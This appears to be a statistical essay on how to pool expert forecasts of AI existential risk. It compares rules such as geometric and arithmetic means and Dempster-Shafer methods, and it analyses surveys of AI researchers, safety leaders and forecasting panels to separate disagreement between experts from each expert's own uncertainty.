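pooled odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) × (1 − π)/π

One rule for combining two forecasts multiplies their odds and divides by the odds of the forecasters' shared prior. For forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, the result is 0.03% if the prior was 50% and 2.9% if the prior was 1%. Surveys of AI risk seldom ask for a prior, and respondents may not share one. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) proposes a rule for cases where the prior is unknown. This rule uses only the reported forecasts and one adjustable parameter.

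When experts have read the same papers, multiplying their odds counts that evidence twice. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for shared information and multiplication for private information. If two experts have read the same evidence and both say 25%, geometric pooling gives 25%.

Many groups share only part of their evidence. One adjustment for this, called extremizing, is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. With two experts, a factor of 1 gives the geometric mean of their odds and a factor of 2 gives the product. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. For the group at 0.12% and 20%, a factor of 1.5 would lower the estimate from 1.7% to 0.23%. The estimate for the group at 5% and 95% would stay at 50%.

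Evidence on which rule predicts best is mixed. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median and the average of log-odds consistently beat the average of probabilities on single yes/no questions. One of them simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Averaging log-odds worked better in this simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more of the news. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, however, averaging log-odds did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean. All these tests need questions with known answers, so they can't be used to score estimates of human extinction.

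Sceptical and concerned experts have access to the same published arguments about AI risk, so multiplying their odds would probably overcount the evidence. Choosing between the arithmetic and geometric means is harder. The geometric mean is reasonable if the camps weigh the same considerations slightly differently. But if they rely on incompatible theories of how AI will develop, and a decision-maker can't tell which is right, their forecasts are like the outputs of one person's rival models, so the arithmetic mean is appropriate.

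### The dispute over a 1.6% estimate

In 2022 this choice became central to an argument about the size of the risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay published under the name Froolow, Bates estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented. Bates used a model from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe is the last of six steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build AGI, and its power must grow until it permanently disempowers humanity. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying all six probabilities gives the overall risk.

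Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average answers ranged from 57% to 97% per step and multiplied to 18.7%. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. A single low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% multiply to about 1.3%. About half of the artificial forecasts came out below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 forecasts was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

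The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts is about 9.7%. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives almost the same figure, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. The 1.6% summarizes the same forecasts, so the gap between it and the 9.7% comes entirely from the pooling rule. The 18.7% is higher than both because Bates averaged the answers to each step as odds, which raises the average when most answers are high and a few are low.

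Critics replied that a person's bets should follow the arithmetic mean of their own beliefs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a bet has a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and the bettor gains $80 for a win and loses $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is the arithmetic mean, 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance, so someone who used it would expect to lose $11 on average and would turn the bet down.

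This reply still allows a person to use geometric pooling first, to decide what to believe after hearing several experts, and then take the arithmetic mean over the possibilities they still consider open. Bates described the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in. On that interpretation they are possibilities, and the figure for betting is 9.7%.

Random mixing also breaks up each respondent's set of answers. If one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each, their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which lowers the mean to 25% and hides the split between the two respondents. Bates warned that the method is very sensitive to correlations between steps, and that the survey may not represent reality.

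Bates considered the spread of results more important than the 1.6%, and recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice would hold under a different pooling rule, but it assumes that the different risk levels correspond to facts someone could discover. Respondents could give only a single probability for each step, so the survey could not distinguish people who saw a step as a coin toss from people undecided between two theories. Some respondents told Bates that they had two-peaked views that they couldn't enter.

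### Belief and Plausibility

Both means return 50% for two experts who say 5% and 95%, and also for two who each say 50%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests methods from Dempster–Shafer theory that can distinguish these pairs. The theory keeps ignorance separate from evidence for and against an event.

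In Lohn's example, someone has seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn describes the chance of rolling a star with a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, here [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], where the ignorance comes from the three unseen faces. Belief is the certainty for a star, or 1/6. Plausibility is that certainty plus the ignorance, or 4/6. A probability based only on the visible faces would be 1/3.

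Two people can give the same estimate of AI risk but differ in how much they think they know. Lohn represents a view with three numbers, which are the certainty for catastrophe, the certainty against it, and ignorance. He calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A risk of 25% could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who claims to know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who claims to know almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is 1 minus the certainty against it, is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second. Lohn also shows that groups with estimates of 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe (the first number) and differ only in the evidence they see against it and in how ignorant they think they are. Another common way to calculate probability splits ignorance equally between the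 two outcomes, which would change the second person's estimate from 25% to about 50%.

Lohn combines two independent experts' estimates by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other. A product counts as evidence for catastrophe if both parts are evidence for it, or if one is and the other is ignorance. The same rule applies to evidence against catastrophe. If one part is evidence for catastrophe and the other is evidence against it, the product counts as conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest so that the total is 1.

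Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and another gives 95%, and neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.05, 0.95, 0] and [0.95, 0.05, 0]. Agreement on catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and agreement on no catastrophe is also 0.0475. The conflict is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so Yager's rule gives [0.0475, 0.0475, 0.905]. For two experts who both say 50%, it gives [0.25, 0.25, 0.5]. Dempster's rule gives 50% for both pairs. The table compares the rules, assuming no expert admits any ignorance.

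| Two experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Dempster's rule | Belief and Plausibility under Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% and 75% |
| 5% and 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4.75% and 95.25% |
| 5% and 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.28% | 0.25% and 9.75% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0.02% and 20.1% |

When experts state no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds, so two experts at 5% pool to 0.28%. Yager's rule does respond to polarization, but its conflict figure mixes disagreement between experts with the uncertainty within each expert's forecast. Two experts who both say 50% have a conflict of 0.5 although they agree completely. For any two experts who state no ignorance, the conflict equals twice the within-person uncertainty plus four times the between-person disagreement, as the variance equation defines them.

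The results also depend heavily on what experts mean by their numbers. Lohn combines one expert who is 15% confident in catastrophe with another who is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% are confidence that catastrophe won't happen, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 4.2%. If they are ignorance, Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. An analyst can also treat experts as only partly reliable and move the remainder to ignorance. With 30% reliability, Yager's rule assigns 0.57 to ignorance for the pair at 5% and 95%, and 0.54 for the pair who are both at 50%. This removes most of the contrast between polarized disagreement and shared uncertainty, because most of the ignorance now comes from the analyst's doubts about the experts.

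### Paradoxes of the combination rules

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, devised the standard objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards the diagnoses on which they conflict, which leaves the tumour as certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning the conflicting 99.99% of the combined belief to ignorance.

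With only two outcomes, Dempster's rule lets one expert who says exactly 0% override any number who say 95%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined, because the rule works by scaling up the agreement between experts and these two have none. The geometric mean of odds has the same two problems.

Yager's rule can give different results depending on the order in which experts are combined. With three experts at 5%, 5% and 95%, combining the two who agree and then adding the third assigns 0.86 to ignorance. Starting with one expert from each side and then adding the other 5% assigns less than 0.05. Combining all the experts at once removes the dependence on order, but then adding experts who agree can increase ignorance. For example, ten experts who all say 5% produce a Plausibility of about 40%. Dempster's rule gives the same ten experts a combined risk of about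 one in six trillion, which is too low if they share their evidence.

Lohn acknowledges that these methods can produce strange and varied results, that no method is always best, and that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. Experts may also be worse at judging the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities, which they have practised more. Lohn's main recommendation, which doesn't require a combination rule, is that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. If Bates's survey had included those questions, it could have begun to separate respondents with good reasons for an answer near 50% from those with almost no evidence either way.

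## What surveys of experts show about the spread of opinion

The largest set of extinction estimates from AI researchers comes from the 2023 survey in which the mean was three times the median. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, the team divided respondents at random among three extinction questions. For the broadest question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

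### A long tail among AI researchers

The answers to that question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. By the variance equation, disagreement between people makes up 39% of the total variance, and uncertainty within each person makes up the other 61%.

Other published figures roughly outline the distribution. On each of the three extinction questions, at least 41% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The interquartile range on the broadest question was 19 points wide. Since its lower end can't be above the median of 5%, its upper end must lie between 19% and 24%, and about a quarter of respondents gave an estimate at least that high. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Answers therefore become less common as the estimates rise,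 and nothing in these figures suggests a gap between a group with low estimates and a group with high ones. The figures don't rule out a small cluster of higher answers, for example at 50%.

Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers show more directly how much doubt each person had. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. In a polarized group, few people on either side would give the other side's outcome that much probability.

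Researchers may not realize how widely their views differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when AI would reach that level. Only 10% answered "a lot" and 44% "not much", although the dates they gave varied very widely. In the same set of questions, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

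These answers date from October 2023, and opinion may have changed since. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the new results as still to come. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as his human benchmark in November 2026.

Kauk asked 241 large language models the broadest extinction question. Their answers had a median of 10% and a standard deviation of only 4.6 percentage points. Disagreement between models makes up about 2% of the total variance, so their answers fit the pattern of shared uncertainty, with a low average. But the models may be repeating what people have written. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among humans.

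### A higher centre among safety leaders

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also include risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

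The table compares the summit with the three groups of AI researchers and with the language models.

| Who answered, and about what | Number | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Disagreement's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, on future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 39% |
| AI researchers, on inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 43% |
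| AI researchers, on the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 40% |
| Summit attendees, on all causes before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% | 24.2 points | 26% |
| Language models, on future AI advances | 241 | 10% | 10.2% | 4.6 points | 2% |

The summit attendees' estimates were spread about as widely as the researchers', but disagreement accounts for a much smaller share of the total variance because their mean is closer to 50%, where the variance of a yes/no event is largest. Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more. Even so, about three-quarters of the variance comes from doubt within each person, since someone who says 25% or 35% is far from sure of either outcome.

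The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a long tail above them and a second, smaller cluster from 50% upwards. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing two peaks in the probabilities themselves. It is weak evidence, because only about fifteen people, roughly a quarter of the group, gave 50% or more, and their answers were spread from 50% to 95%. A handful of people rounding to 50% could produce a cluster of that size.

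Some of the spread also came from different readings of the question. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different numbers. A clearer definition would remove this part of the spread, which looks like disagreement about the risk.

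Differing views on how soon powerful AI will arrive explain little of the spread in risk estimates. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so one answer accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. Expected dates were more clearly connected to what attendees wanted to fund. When asked about spending on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, attendees gave an average answer of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), which is close to no change. But those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

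### Clusters of beliefs and clusters of people

The clearest claim that AI experts fall into two camps comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which reports a survey of 111 of them. Of the 1,090 people invited, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, 10% responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could simply turn off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophic risk was overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The survey's author, Severin Field, describes these as two world views, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

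Field derives the two world views from correlations between statements. A correlation shows that people who agree more than average with one statement tend to agree more, or less, than average with another, but it doesn't show whether people form separate groups. Height and weight are correlated among adults, for example, but most adults are near the middle on both, with no gap between a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Experts could likewise lie along a single scale from unconcerned to very concerned, with most in the middle, and still produce every correlation in the survey. The correlations Field reports can also be fairly weak, since the minimum for including one was 0.25, the same strength as the weak link between dates and risk at the summit.

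The spread of the ratings also leaves open whether the experts were polarized. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had chosen 1 and half 5, and 1.41 if they had used all five options equally. For the nine statements it was between 1.03 and 1.32, so the experts did not divide evenly between the two extremes. They could still have divided between mild disagreement and mild agreement, since an even split between 2 and 4 has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst could check by adding up each person's ratings across the related statements and looking for a gap in the totals. A clear gap would show a division in general attitudes, but two people with opposite attitudes might both put the risk of extinction at 10%.

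Field's survey shows a large difference between professions. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme. If Field had recruited fifty, the sample might have had a second peak without any change in what experts as a whole believe. The supposed camps also overlap on some questions. Although 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them.

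Later interviews suggest another divide, between researchers at frontier AI companies and those in universities. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and the two groups differed over whether automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave "about even" odds that the argument for such an explosion was broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. That median could reflect two camps of similar size, but 25 interviews can't show how many researchers belong to each.

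### What happens to the spread when experts see each other's answers

The surveys described so far recorded each person's view once. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see anonymous summaries of the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

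On average, experts gave catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities a probability of 21.5%, assuming no further measures against AI risks. They also gave considerable weight to the middle levels of harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts were more unsure about how large the harm would be than about whether it would occur. But the average distribution would look the same if some experts had put nearly all of their probability on moderate harm and others nearly all on catastrophe. Individual answers showed some of this division. Experts' typical expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, the middle level, but their probabilities for catastrophe differed sharply.

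Between rounds, the researchers showed participants histograms of the group's ratings and the explanations people had given. This can narrow the spread for good reasons, as some experts may discover that they misread a definition or learn from an argument they hadn't considered. But experts may also move towards the group just to avoid being outliers. Anonymity reduces the pressure from high-status colleagues, but a histogram still shows people how far they are from everyone else.

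A small amount of such movement can change how divided a group appears. Suppose a group split evenly between estimates of 5% and 95% sees a histogram of its answers, and everyone moves one-fifth of the way towards the mean. The two camps are now at 14% and 86%. The mean is still 50%, but disagreement's share of the variance has fallen from 81% to 52%. If people moved only to fit in, the variance equation would attribute more of the variance to within-person uncertainty, although nobody had become less sure of their original view.

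The researchers also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which made it easy to leave them unchanged and probably worked against convergence. Only 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the spread would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. Comparing the same people's first-round and last-round answers would separate dropout from changes of mind. All the likely biases except the pre-filled answers favour agreement, so it is hard to attribute the sharp differences that remained over catastrophe to the method.

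Experts also rated which groups in society were most vulnerable to each risk and which were most responsible for addressing it. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the scale, since experts could not answer above the top option. But a median near the middle of the scale can also hide a good deal of disagreement.

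Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it. They attribute disagreement about responsibility largely to differences in values, which more data on AI risks would not settle. For example, experts may differ on whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for what others do with it.

### Who answers

People who worry about AI may be more willing to complete a survey about it. The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered each participant $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then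 be roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5%, the same as the recorded median.

As a second check, people who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%. The median was 9% among people who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal. Other differences in who took part affect the results in different ways. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also responded less often than average, but gave a higher median risk, 10%.

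These checks support the median more strongly than the mean or the share of very high estimates. Suppose a tenth of the respondents were especially worried, with an average estimate of 50%, but such people make up only 2% of all AI researchers. Correcting for this would leave the median at 5% but lower the mean from 16.2% to 13.2%. A survey can therefore have a reliable median and still overstate the share of researchers with very high estimates.

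Surveying a different population has a much larger effect. When Kestin and Soares asked the audience at Soares's talk an adapted version of the broadest question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. They think self-selection probably explains part of the difference, along with the changes to the question. The summit's participants were also a selected group, because the organizers invited people who had already decided to devote their careers to existential risk. This selection removed the sceptical end of the range, so nobody there gave an estimate below 5%, while about half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less.

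Yet the two groups' estimates overlap a great deal. A quarter of the summit attendees gave 14% or less, and about a quarter of the AI researchers gave around 20% or more. Summit attendance is a reason to expect a higher estimate, but it doesn't reliably predict any one person's estimate.

### How the question affects the answer

Two of the three extinction questions in the 2023 survey got inconsistent answers. One group estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This risk is part of the total risk from AI advances, so it can't be larger than the total. Yet its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the broader question, and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. With samples of this size, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents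 may also have estimated the risk on the assumption that humans had already lost control.

The question with five outcomes also gave inconsistent results. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction, and the question assumed that AI would surpass humans, so the probability should be at least about as high as in the extinction questions. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9% and fewer respondents gave high probabilities. One in ten gave 25% or more, whereas about a quarter had given roughly 20% or more on the broadest extinction question. Respondents may have been reluctant to put much on any one outcome because they had to divide 100% among five.

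Forecasts of dates depended even more on the question's format. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead named future years and asked for the probability by each one, the 50% point was 34 years away. The combined forecast across both formats was 2047, compared with 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same achievement.

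The largest wording effect comes from a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. In one version, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates in this version were lower than in the other by a factor of almost a million.

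If a similar effect applied to AI researchers, it would change the distribution of their estimates as well as the average. Dividing every answer in the 2023 survey by 1,000 would leave the ratio between any two people's estimates unchanged. But disagreement's share of the variance would fall from 39% to about 0.03%, because nearly all the estimates would be close to zero on a linear scale. Most of the variance would still lie within people, but that would no longer be much evidence of whether they agreed.

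AI Impacts doubts that researchers who answer 5% really mean something tiny. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a minute chance. These are good arguments against a rounding error, but weaker ones against the possibility that the examples changed what people believed, since someone who has just thought about lightning may judge extinction differently. AI Impacts adds that only one study has observed the effect, and that researchers who have thought more about AI give somewhat higher estimates. But Grace and colleagues caution that some people may think more about AI because they are already worried.

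The wording problem is worst for answers near zero. AI Impacts accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for small fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the mean or median, but it matters a lot for pooling rules that use odds. According to Kauk, answers to the broadest question ranged from 0% to 100%, so the geometric mean of their odds is undefined. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If 5% of the answers were zeros, using one in a million instead of one in a thousand would lower the pooled odds by 29%.

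Answers of 50% are also hard to interpret, because people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. The published summaries of the 2023 and summit surveys don't separate such answers from considered estimates. In a survey that offers bands of probability, someone with no idea may choose the middle one, which is where the median of Kestin and Soares's audience fell. Suppose a tenth of the 1,321 researchers wrote 50% without meaning it. Removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4%, leave the median at about 5%, and raise disagreement's share of the variance only slightly, from 39% to 41%.

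AI researchers can seem unconcerned about existential risk when a survey doesn't ask them for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not their main concern. That is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%, because an open question shows what comes to mind first but reveals little about how likely people think other outcomes are. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and someone can hold that view while also seeing a real chance of extinction.

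### Which patterns hold up

The best-supported pattern is a wide, lopsided spread of opinion among AI researchers. It appears in all three extinction questions in 2023 and in the 2022 answers to two of them, which had the same medians and almost the same standard deviations. Most researchers give estimates well below 50%, a substantial minority give 10% or more, and a few give very high ones. Disagreement between people accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variance in each case. The central estimate varies greatly with the population surveyed, as the summit shows, but even people selected for their concern about existential risk differ by tens of percentage points.

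The share of experts who give high estimates is much less certain, because it depends on who responds, what they mean by 50% and whether the question offers other outcomes. At the low end, the surveys can't distinguish researchers who put the risk at one in a thousand from those who put it at one in a billion. Sceptics could therefore disagree with one another by large amounts on a logarithmic scale.

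None of the surveys establishes polarized disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. Field's two world views concern related beliefs rather than that probability, the experts in the Delphi study differ over the tail without any reported gap between them, and the second cluster at the summit contains too few people to show polarization. The raw answers to the 2023 survey are public, so anyone can test them for two peaks, but the test would have to allow for people's preference for round numbers, because clusters of answers at 5%, 10% and 50% could look like separate camps. Every answer between the 45th and 50th percentiles, for example, is 5%.

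## What a panel that reports its own uncertainty shows

Most of the surveys in the last section recorded one probability per person, so analysts had to infer each person's uncertainty from it. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), participants report their uncertainty directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel roughly monthly since June 2025, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves. They include 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

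The institute pays experts about $2,000 for a year, which gives people with no strong feelings about AI a reason to take part. Even so, people with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those invited. The institute defines such ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk. When Murphy and colleagues reduced these respondents' weight to 14%, the overall results hardly changed.

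### From three percentiles to a distribution

When a question concerns a quantity, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030, each expert gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The analysts fit a curve to these three numbers by minimizing the squared differences between its percentiles and the expert's. The curve is a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. The analysts then average all the experts' curves into a pooled distribution and split its variance into within-person uncertainty and between-person disagreement, with the same formula that economists use for their surveys.

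The choice of curve strongly affects the variance because half of each expert's probability lies outside the range they gave, and outcomes far from the centre contribute most to a variance. If an expert's quartiles lie one unit either side of the median, the variance is 1.33 for a flat distribution, 2.20 for a bell curve and 4.16 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. A panel whose variance is 49% within-person with bell curves would be at 37% with flat distributions and 65% with Laplace ones, even though each expert's three numbers stay the same. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

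The curves also can't represent some kinds of doubt, because neither family allows two separate peaks in the middle of the range. An expert who expects driverless cars to provide either about 10% of trips or about 60%, depending on regulation, gets a curve that puts substantial probability on the values in between.

Disagreement and individual doubt can also be compared in the raw answers, without fitted curves. On driverless trips in 2030, the middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 10% to 40%, a width of 30 points. The experts' median 25th percentile was 8% and their median 75th percentile was 35%, a width of 27 points. For the share of new drug sales in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the two widths were 40 and 33 points. Disagreement and doubt are again similar in size, so the near-even split probably doesn't come from the fitted curves.

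### An even split between doubt and disagreement

Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The table gives the split for three of these questions.

| Question | Year | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Within-person uncertainty | Between-person disagreement |
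|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2027 | 2.7% to 20.1% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| New drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 41% | 59% |
| New drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 41% | 59% |
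| New drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% | 52% |

An even split rules out both pure shared uncertainty, where everyone would give much the same range, and a panel of people who are each nearly certain of a different answer. But it doesn't show whether the best guesses form two camps. Suppose every expert's distribution is a bell curve of the same width, with half the experts sharing one centre and half sharing another. If disagreement makes up half the variance, the two centres are exactly two standard deviations apart. That is too close for the pooled distribution to have two peaks, so the camps could be seen only in the best guesses themselves.

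The written explanations contain both kinds of variation. One expert described feeling torn between thinking that people have overhyped AI and thinking that humans cling to a false belief in their own uniqueness. Evidence could reduce this doubt between two theories. Others disagreed about AI progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. One saw nothing in that period to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years, while another thought the progress had already been immense and could lead to highly autonomous systems.

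Looking further ahead can raise or lower the within-person share, the part of the variance that comes from individual doubt rather than disagreement. For work hours, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution rises from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. The within-person share falls from 65% to 53%, because the variance from individual doubt grows about twelvefold while the variance from disagreement grows about twentyfold. For AI-discovered drugs, the within-person share rises between 2030 and 2040.

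Members of the public were more certain of their forecasts than experts were. Within-person uncertainty made up 37% of the variation in the public's forecasts, compared with 49% for experts. On driverless trips in 2030, it made up only 34% for the public. The public's best guesses were closer together than the experts', with the middle half covering 24 percentage points rather than 30, but the typical member of the public gave a range of only 15 points, compared with 27 for experts. Disagreement made up a larger share of the public's variation because individuals expressed less doubt.

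The pooled distribution describes the panel's opinion and isn't necessarily its best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that the average of well-calibrated distributions is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated chances don't match how often things happen.

### Occupation explains little of the disagreement

Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every forecast where the direction of the answer clearly indicated more or less AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. With 68 to 119 people in each profession, the tests could have missed moderate differences but would have detected large and consistent ones.

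Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found the same pattern in a separate survey of economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Differences between these groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. An official who invites one economist and one computer scientist, hoping to hear both sides, may therefore hear two similar forecasts, or two that differ for reasons unrelated to the experts' professions.

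Superforecasters differed from experts somewhat more. They expected less progress on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, with no significant difference on the rest. Their median forecast for driverless trips in 2030 was 8%, compared with the experts' 20%. But they expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of new drug sales in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

These results could be reconciled with Field's survey, where safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophe than academics or people in industry. LEAP's four categories don't separate safety researchers from their colleagues, and its early questions were about progress and adoption rather than danger. Safety researchers could still have unusual views about catastrophe while agreeing with everyone else on topics such as driverless cars.

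### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

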